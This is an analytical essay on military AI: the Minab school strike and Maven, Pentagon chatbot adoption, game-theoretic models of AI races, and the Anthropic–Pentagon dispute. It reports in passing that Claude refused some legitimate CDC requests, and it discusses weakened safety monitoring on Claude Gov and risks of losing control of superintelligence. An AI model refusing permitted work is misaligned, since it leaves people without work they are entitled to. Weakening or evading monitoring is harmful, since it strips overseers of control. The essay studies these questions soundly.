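CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the targeting platform did contain warnings to re-check old intelligence, and that personnel ignored them for "expediency". That would mean people in a hurry overrode correct warnings. If staff were instead waiting for a warning that never came, their trust in the software was part of the cause. Both could be true of different people or different parts of the system.

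It remains unconfirmed whether AI contributed to the Minab school strike. Anonymous officials say that over-reliance on it did, but the Pentagon hasn't published its findings and reportedly plans to hold them until after the November elections. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't show that any AI system independently decided to attack the school. It's unclear whether Maven ranked the site, whether Claude processed any information about it, and whether people would have noticed the playground in a slower review.

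The case only partly supports Sullivan's point about secrecy. Satellite images, leaks and letters from more than 160 members of Congress brought much of the story out within months, although a strike on a school full of children attracts far more attention than one on a wrongly chosen house or car. The bigger difference from the sepsis tool is that hospitals could read about the tool's failures and decide not to buy it, while the US military struck thousands more targets in Iran before its investigators had explained what went wrong at the school.

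### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project has a different objection. It thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. This objection would hold even if armed forces adopted AI no faster than anyone else.

Its main example is medicine. To adopt a sepsis tool, a hospital needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training for its doctors, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT for a second opinion without any of these. In one study, 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The group also points out that xAI's chatbot Grok once spent hours calling itself "MechaHitler", and that millions of people were asking it for facts again soon after xAI restored it.

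The group bases most of its case on three early adopters, and it has the least evidence for the military. It admits that it doesn't know the details of military use, and relies on the July 2025 contracts, which it hadn't expected until late 2026. Although the group is known for forecasting fast progress, this forecast was more than a year too late, though it was wrong only about when the Pentagon would sign contracts.

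A few bold adopters of AI hardly change economic growth, which depends on what most firms do, but even one can cause serious harm. An army that trusts a poor targeting system too much can kill many people, however careful other armies are. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI will take decades to change the economy, and the AI Futures Project could be right that we can infer little from this about how soon someone will use AI dangerously.

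The figures on doctors and lawyers also complicate Sullivan's case. Both groups took up chatbots within a year or two, without pressure from a foreign rival or an order from a minister. If armed forces adopt chatbots as quickly, that isn't evidence of anything peculiar to war. The relevant comparison is between military and civilian uses where mistakes are equally serious, such as choosing targets and diagnosing sepsis.

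### Buying a tool and relying on it

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, shows how large the gap can be between buying an AI tool and relying on it. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for its three million military and civilian staff. It had 80,000 users at the start, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reported more than a million unique users two months later. By late September, about two thirds of the workforce had used it within one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

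These counts don't all measure the same thing. For example, Constantin described the 1.5 million people in June as daily users, while *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes them only as having used the platform. Even on a cautious reading, few employers of that size have introduced any software so quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The Pentagon's user counts likewise don't show how much work is done with the chatbots. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, early users liked the platform for writing memos, slides and recommendations for awards, but some doubted that it could do much more. These military uses don't involve weapons, and a mistake in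 a slide is usually harmless, so the platform's popularity doesn't show whether the factors that usually slow adoption fail to do so when mistakes are deadly.

The Pentagon has also been slower to add models than its leaders wanted. Hegseth's memo had asked for new models within 30 days of their public release. On 9 February 2026, the Pentagon announced a partnership to put ChatGPT on the platform. Nearly seven months later, on 1 September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that staff were getting it.

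The partnership may have needed negotiations that a routine update wouldn't, so the two periods aren't strictly comparable. But security approval is a known bottleneck. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the department is now testing AI agents that would do part of the approval paperwork.

Maven has fewer users than GenAI.mil, but trusting it has far greater consequences. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven was about 60 per cent accurate at recognising objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Military Times reported that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. An officer who knew those figures had good reason to check everything the system produced. Two years later, if the leaks about Minab are accurate, Central Command relied on Maven to catch errors that its own staff had missed.

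The 2024 figures may not describe the version in use in 2026, and recognising a vehicle in an image is a different task from noticing that a database entry is out of date. The system may have improved enough to deserve more trust, or its users may have come to rely on it before it had. Determining which happened would require error rates from actual operations, which the Pentagon hasn't released.

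Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States, Israel and Ukraine. Sullivan writes that China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also racing to adopt military AI, but there is little public evidence about them. The Belfer Center group, for instance, cites Chinese university researchers who used a commercial model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations, which is research and not yet adoption by an army. It also cites an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. This shows that armed forces are buying more AI, but not how much their officers rely on it, which can come years after the purchase.

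## How military stakes change a race between rivals

When one army adopts AI quickly, its rivals have a reason to hurry too, and perhaps to test less. This is an example of race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to cut back on safety for fear of falling behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can manage that pressure in civilian life. Whether their argument applies to armed forces depends mainly on how much a country loses if its rival gets ahead.

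### Why civilian races look manageable

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat firms and countries separately. A regulator can end a race between firms by making them pay for the harm they cause, as happened with meatpackers and steamboat companies. It can also inspect their procedures, or require labels and certificates where customers can't judge safety. Aviation regulators, for example, have held AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering those standards to speed up adoption.

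Regulation doesn't always work. Social media companies competed to build feeds that rely more and more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators were slow partly because researchers still disagree about which harms social media causes, whereas people can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product. Military AI looks more like social media in this respect. Months after the Minab school strike, outsiders still can't tell what part software played in it.

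No regulator stands above countries, so Narayanan and Kapoor need a different argument for them. They point out that a country which regulates AI badly will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself. Unlike a careless meatpacker, it can't pass the harm on to others, so it has no obvious reason to race. They also saw little sign of a race in early 2025. American state legislators had introduced 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them. The talk of beating China was about developing models, and there was no similar rush to adopt them carelessly.

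Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to nuclear technology. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. People near a reactor bore the safety risks, and in many countries a public backlash held the industry back. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI, but they allow that nuclear weapons might be the right one for military AI.

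The consequences of coming second explain more of the contrast than the location of the accidents does. A country with fewer reactors than its neighbour can burn coal or import electricity, but a country without a bomb may have to give in to one that has it. Location can't fully explain the contrast, because weapons programmes had local accidents too. In 1957 a waste tank exploded at the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak and contaminated a large area of Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union went on making plutonium.

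So the argument about countries works only if falling behind does them little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home so that their AI industry wins worldwide, though they saw no indication of this. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. This is a sign of that attitude in military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor left out.

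The analogy also depends on being able to tell civilian technology from military technology. International inspectors visit civilian reactors to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Inspecting a general-purpose AI model would be harder, because the same copy can draft memos and rank military targets.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a mathematical model, which later researchers still use as a starting point, of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

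A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Military stakes are part of e, so a country that fears domination by its rival has a higher e than one that fears losing some exports.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

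s = μ/(en), or total safety if this exceeds 1

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and disaster occurs half the time. With five teams and the same values of μ and e, the risk is 80 per cent. If there are only two teams and their enmity falls to 0.5, both take every precaution.

When everyone knows everyone's capability and the best team leads the second by Δ, the second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to Δ below the leader's level, s. It would then expect a payoff of s − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − e)s from letting the leader win, so overtaking is not worthwhile if s is no higher than Δ/e. A leader with a large lead can therefore be careful without being overtaken, but one that is nearly level with its rival can take hardly any precautions.

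The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Less enmity between teams reduces risk in nearly every case. Surprisingly, risk is always lowest when teams don't know who is ahead, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no reason to gamble. A higher μ also reduces risk because it makes skill matter more than cutting corners.

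In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) applied a similar model to a dangerous new military technology. They found that learning about a rival can raise or lower risk, because countries compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

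I am wary of applying the result about ignorance to armies. The teams in the 2013 model assume that an unknown rival is about average. The military planners Sullivan describes assume the worst, so keeping them ignorant could make them less careful.

### A worked game

A smaller game with invented numbers isolates the effect of military stakes. Two equally capable rivals develop AI, and each chooses to be careful or hasty. If only one is hasty, it wins. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The winner gets 10 and the loser gets −L, but if there is a catastrophe, both get −100 instead. The probability of catastrophe is 0 if both are careful, 10 per cent if one is hasty and 20 per cent if both are.

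| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | L = 2 | L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × L | 4 | −15 |
| Hasty | Careful | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 | −1 |
| Careful | Hasty | −0.9 × L − 0.1 × 100 | −11.8 | −46 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × L) − 0.2 × 100 | −16.8 | −32 |

At L = 2, the loser gives up a little, as a country might if its rival's software sold better. Each side does best by being careful whatever the other does (4 is better than −1, and −11.8 is better than −16.8), so nobody has to enforce carefulness.

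At L = 40, losing might mean giving up territory or living under threat. Haste is now each rival's best choice whatever the other does, because it gives −1 instead of −15 if the other is careful, and −32 instead of −46 if the other is hasty. So both choose haste and get −32 each, although they would have got −15 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful wouldn't help by itself, because each side could improve its result from −15 to −1 by breaking it.

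The switch from care to haste comes at L = 12. Care and haste are equally good against a careful rival when 5 − L/2 = −1, and against a hasty one when −0.9L − 10 = −16 − 0.4L. Both equations give L = 12. The race can start even when losing is far less bad than the catastrophe. The technology is equally dangerous on both sides of the switch, and the only difference is how bad it is to lose.

### Which assumptions drive the result

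The point at which the rivals switch from being careful to racing depends heavily on how harmful and how likely the catastrophe is. If the harm is D instead of 100, they switch at L = 0.2D − 8, so a harm greater than 240 would make both careful even at L = 40. If haste were twice as risky, the switch would rise to L = 34. If it were half as risky, the switch would fall to L = 1, and the rivals would race even at L = 2. Officials who think the danger is small will race for smaller stakes, whether or not they are right.

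The game also assumes that a lone hasty rival always wins. If haste raised its chance only from 50 to 75 per cent, the switching point would rise to 30. The advantage of haste depends partly on how soon the other side notices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a model of two states that have agreed not to race, in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each.

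Suppose that winning is worth 2 and losing is worth nothing. If the rival notices a violation at once, the violator has about an even chance of winning and expects at most 1, so it gains nothing by cheating. If the violator could secretly build up a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would expect up to 1.8. Cheating would then be worthwhile unless the race had more than a 44 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

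Narayanan and Kapoor would object that accidents mostly hurt the country that causes them. Suppose each rival suffers only its own accidents, and that an accident lowers its payoff by 100 without changing who wins. Haste lowers a rival's payoff by 10 on average through accidents, but it also raises its chance of winning by 50 percentage points, whatever the other does. Winning rather than losing is worth 10 + L, so the better chance is worth half of that, which is 6 at L = 2 and 25 at L = 40. Local accidents are enough to deter haste in the first case but not in the second, which fits the history of nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

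The calculation assumes that a second hasty rival adds as much danger as the first. In the 2013 model only the winner's precautions matter, so a losing team's haste adds no danger. If the risk here were 10 per cent with either one or two hasty rivals, care would still be the best reply to care at L = 2, but haste would be the best reply to haste, because it would yield −6.4 rather than −11.8. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to be careful as long as it believes the other will be. At L = 40 the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals who distrust each other can therefore end up racing even at low stakes. Reassurance can prevent that race, but it isn't enough at high stakes.

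### Newer models

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) studied a choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant mental work. In their model, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured in multiples of the benefit from a safe win. The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0 to 1 and depends partly on how fast a win turns into military superiority.

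For equal rivals with W = 1 and little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds for C. Above about 1.6, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses. Above about 8.9, it does best to pause even if its rival races. Between these values, the states are in a trust dilemma. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so lower military stakes make pausing easier even if nobody becomes more afraid of AI.

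Roussel and colleagues found that when rivals are unequal, the leader can pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is more reassuring about some rivalries. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

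Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence includes the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and the safety institutes that followed. I find this weak, because governments can sign declarations without giving up much. President Trump has also revoked one of the measures they cite, the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

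Other recent models predict a race, mostly because of how they define the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sets a country's security equal to its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. Since safety work slows progress, each country cuts it to the minimum. But the formula leaves out the harm from a disaster, so even a country with no rivalry (ψ = 0) would cut safety work.

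*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include the harm from ruin, and the players still deploy AI too early. Each player counts the harm D to itself but ignores the equal harm to the other, so the total harm is 2D. This result applies to races in which the winner takes nearly everything, which are also the races Roussel and colleagues found hardest to stop.

AI systems may differ in how they advise people to play such games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) describes a defence minister negotiating with a rival over autonomous strike drones, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. This is only one scenario, and slightly different wording might change either answer. Still, the Pentagon has arranged to use models from both companies, so the choice of supplier could affect the advice its staff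 receive.

### Is there an arms race?

Paul Scharre doesn't think there is an AI arms race. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he said that the best independent estimates put AI at about 1 per cent of the US military budget, and that this was "not even a priority". The interview is undated but probably took place in 2024, because the interviewer says Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* came out six years earlier. Scharre gave roughly the same figure in his interview with Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025. He sees an "adoption competition", where success depends on whose organisations learn to use AI well.

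One per cent of a budget of roughly $850 billion is about $8.5 billion, close to the $9.2 billion that the Belfer Center group cites for the whole world in 2023. Either the United States accounted for nearly all military spending on AI, or the two estimates count different things. Both interviews took place before the Acceleration Strategy, so the share may have risen since.

Military spending is a poor measure of this race because private companies pay to develop the leading models. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the Pentagon's share of global research and development spending had fallen from 36 per cent in 1960 to 3 per cent. An army can now buy a model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to develop.

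Competition over adoption also does not rule out a race to cut safety, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by an arms race. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report that national security experts often called adoption the decisive factor. If so, a country can gain an advantage by removing whatever slows adoption, including testing. Scharre also told Rodriguez that he fears an "arms race in speed", in which armies hand decisions to machines because slower armies would lose. He expects this to take decades.

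The evidence on superintelligence is mixed too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They add that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected to lose 40 by coming second would be unlikely to allow such sales.

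In China, Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. This is one company's plan, and the Chinese government may have other priorities. Like Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rendall and colleagues worry about talk of a race. They fear that American claims about one could persuade China to join in.

### Would winning be worth it?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They accept two assumptions that people use to justify racing: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then ask what else follows from these assumptions.

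Rivals would see an American project to build AI that could defeat their armed forces as a threat to their survival. If they could steal its results, the United States would lose its lead. If they couldn't, they might attack the project before it succeeded. Any AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end American democracy, which advocates of racing say they want to protect.

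Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table lists the column player's payoff first, against the usual convention.) They concede that a country could still rationally race. For example, the United States would race if it saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence but a 20 per cent chance that, if it held back, China would build one.

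*The Manhattan Trap* reaches a different conclusion from the worked game partly because it defines cooperation differently. In the game, two rivals who cooperate by being careful still compete, and one of them loses. In the paper, cooperating means that neither builds superintelligence. Suppose that at L = 40 both countries could stay out and get 0. A country that broke the agreement and built hastily would get −1, so it would do better to stay out. But a country that could build the technology alone and carefully would get 10. The paper's argument therefore requires superintelligence to be dangerous even for a country with no competitor close behind. The paper argues that it is, because only extremely rapid progress could produce a decisive advantage, and such progress would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI.

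The argument also doesn't cover most of today's military AI. A bad targeting system can kill hundreds of people, but it doesn't threaten the survival of the country that deploys it. In the worked game, if the catastrophe's harm to each rival is only 40, haste is the best choice whenever losing carries any penalty. The fear of shared ruin may hold countries back from superintelligence without slowing targeting software.

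A simpler objection to racing is that a lead might not last. Rendall and colleagues cite researchers who expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly, and the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If a loser at L = 40 had an 80 per cent chance of catching up before suffering any harm, its expected loss would be 8, which is below the switch at 12, so both rivals would be careful.

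This works only if governments believe it, and they may find it hard to judge. Pruet and colleagues list how fast AI capabilities spread as one of the open technical questions. The nuclear precedent isn't encouraging either. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, partly because of Soviet spies, and both countries then spent decades racing for the next advantage.

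## Which uses count as misuse when the user is a state

Misuse involves someone who intends the harm, whereas a race between rival governments can end in a disaster that none of them wants. Most people who study misuse have a criminal or a terrorist in mind, and they expect governments to help stop that person. This view works well for phishing and bioterrorism, but it leaves open how to classify cases where an army or an intelligence agency uses the same model to harm people on purpose.

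### The usual picture of misuse

In the usual picture of misuse, someone wants to do harm but lacks a skill, and an AI model supplies it. The developer tries to stop its model from helping, and the police try to catch anyone who gets help anyway.

AI companies have built their safety frameworks around this picture. These policies set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set one threshold for models that could meaningfully help novices create a known biological or chemical threat, and another for models that removed the bottlenecks limiting the scale of cyberattacks. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a higher one for models that could substantially help a moderately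 resourced state weapons programme.

Both frameworks counted some states as a danger, but they set thresholds by what a model could do, and neither had a threshold for harm by a government customer. The companies deal with those customers in usage policies and contracts.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers can do little about misuse in any case, and that the main defences belong downstream of the model, where an attacker has to act in the world. A model writing a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but a mail filter can check the sender and the links. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Although the crash wasn't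 a case of misuse, the remedy was also downstream, since it didn't require redesigning the trading software.

Some arithmetic shows both the appeal of this view and its weak point. Suppose a model refuses a share u of harmful requests, and downstream defences stop a share d of the attacks that remain. If the two work independently, the share of attacks that succeed is:

(1 − u)(1 − d)

Suppose, using invented values, that a model's refusals stop half of all attempts at misuse (u = 0.5) and downstream defences stop 90 per cent of the rest (d = 0.9). Then 5 per cent of attempts succeed. Without the refusals, 10 per cent would succeed, and without the downstream defences, 50 per cent would. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right to focus on downstream defences. But the result depends on somebody running those defences, and for many harms the government runs them. If the government is the attacker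 and can switch off both the refusals and the downstream defences, every attempt succeeds.

### When the user is a government

A government can do harm with AI without breaking any law. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) points out that agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant, a court order or a subpoena to obtain. An AI model could combine many such purchases into a profile of every citizen. Each purchase might be legal, and the officials would say they were looking for criminals, so the result would not count as misuse under either the law or a test of harmful intent. A citizen who lost a job or a visa because of an error in the profile might still consider it misuse.

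A government agency expected to defend networks can also attack them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones. It also runs voluntary tests of AI models under an executive order of June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA is a sensible choice because few others have the expertise. But if it finds that a model is unusually good at breaking into networks, that model is both a danger and a useful tool for the agency.

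Finally, a government can negotiate over safeguards that a criminal would have to evade. The best public description of how this works is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and users agree to a usage policy.

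Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has weaker monitoring than the commercial version. Its monitor can't intervene and only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it relied on the Pentagon's promise to comply.

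There are good reasons to make exceptions for governments. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. An agency that studies dangerous diseases has to ask questions that would be alarming from a stranger. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a year later the government's lawyers cited the refusals in court as evidence that Claude was unreliable.

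### Does the focus on bioweapons hide other uses?

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the usual picture of misuse has directed attention to the wrong weapons. Policymakers who discuss AI's dual use talk mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a danger the paper calls hypothetical. Meanwhile, armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, and civilians are dying as a result.

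Khlaaf and colleagues find this focus in policy as well. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model was above the general threshold in 2024, so armies could use existing models without anybody having to report it. Khlaaf and colleagues also think keeping a model's weights secret achieves little, because attackers can recover training data and parts of a model through ordinary access to it.

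Khlaaf and colleagues propose looking at data instead. Developers train commercial models on information about millions of people, and the researchers say no method reliably prevents a finished model from revealing it. A foreign army could use a commercial model to learn about these people, and any army could use such details to help build a target list. The supply chain is another worry, because nobody can trace all the data and labour that went into a commercial model, and an enemy may have tampered with some of it. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that governments may have to keep personal data out of commercial models and keep military systems entirely separate from them.

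Events since 2024 have supported part of this. The paper's examples of commercial models in targeting were mostly proposals and sales pitches, such as a contractor's offer to generate targeting reports automatically. Its examples of real harm were three Israeli systems, Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, and it acknowledged that none was a general-purpose model. Two years later, Claude was reportedly ranking targets in Iran as part of Maven.

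The same case weakens the argument about training data, though. Maven works on intelligence that the US military collects itself. Claude is probably useful there because it is good at sorting and summarising whatever officers give it, and it would still be good at this if Anthropic had removed every name from its training data. Cleaning the data would mainly protect people whose details an enemy couldn't get elsewhere, and would do little for someone a well-equipped intelligence service was already watching.

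People who concentrate on bioweapons can also reply that the worst case matters most. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any targeting system now in use, and a developer that waited until the danger was no longer hypothetical would act too late. Khlaaf and colleagues don't estimate the size of either risk, so their paper doesn't show which deserves more attention. They also don't show that people would have given surveillance more attention if they had worried less about pathogens. A company can refuse to help with both, and the two need quite different safeguards.

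Under the proposal for separate military models, an army that builds its own model has no outside supplier who might object to how it uses the model. This drawback became clearer in 2026. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was beginning to use frontier models tuned for military work and was removing the one supplier that had openly objected.

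### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. After an 18-month review, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work, even though the company's usage policy already banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil chatbot platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In the January 2026 memo in which he told commanders to hurry, Hegseth also ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

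The two limits still allowed many military uses, including breaking into foreign networks, watching people in other countries, and having Claude rank targets for an officer who made the final decision. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. So the uses that worry Khlaaf and colleagues most were largely outside the dispute.

Anthropic gave different reasons for each limit. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that a lawful use could still do serious harm, because AI makes things possible that lawmakers didn't foresee when they wrote the existing rules. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. As models improve, the concern about reliability in warfare could stop applying, while the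 argument about the law gets stronger.

On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its limits on use. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential to national security.

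Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

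Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo two days earlier. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He objected to terms of use stricter than the law, and claimed that Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions. He complained that the company had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology during an active operation.

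Several of these claims proved weak in court. Anthropic had no way to access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, and the government later dropped its claim that the company had a back door. The "approval role" referred to a meeting in which, by Michael's account, Anthropic said the Pentagon could call to request an exception to a limit. The question about an operation came from an unnamed Anthropic executive, and before the designation Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

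The Pentagon had a better argument than the ones in the memo. The America First Policy Institute was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it says that officials who answer to the public must decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier who can withhold or restrict critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Soldiers could die if a model's restrictions kept it from working during a battle. This is a strong reason not to depend on a supplier that might change its terms in wartime, but a weaker reason to punish one that states its limits in advance, because the Pentagon can buy from somebody else.

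The Pentagon also seems to have accepted similar limits from another supplier. In July, OpenAI published principles under which its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, that is one more limit than Anthropic insisted on. Their effect depends largely on the exact wording of the contracts and on who interprets it. Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's February deal as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was criticising a competitor's contract in the week Anthropic lost its own.

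### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and acted without giving it a fair chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which is the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system.

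In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supplies during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

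The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority didn't dispute Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic had no such motive. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law required malicious intent too. The courts disagreed about the law and about why the Pentagon acted, but neither found that Anthropic meant any harm.

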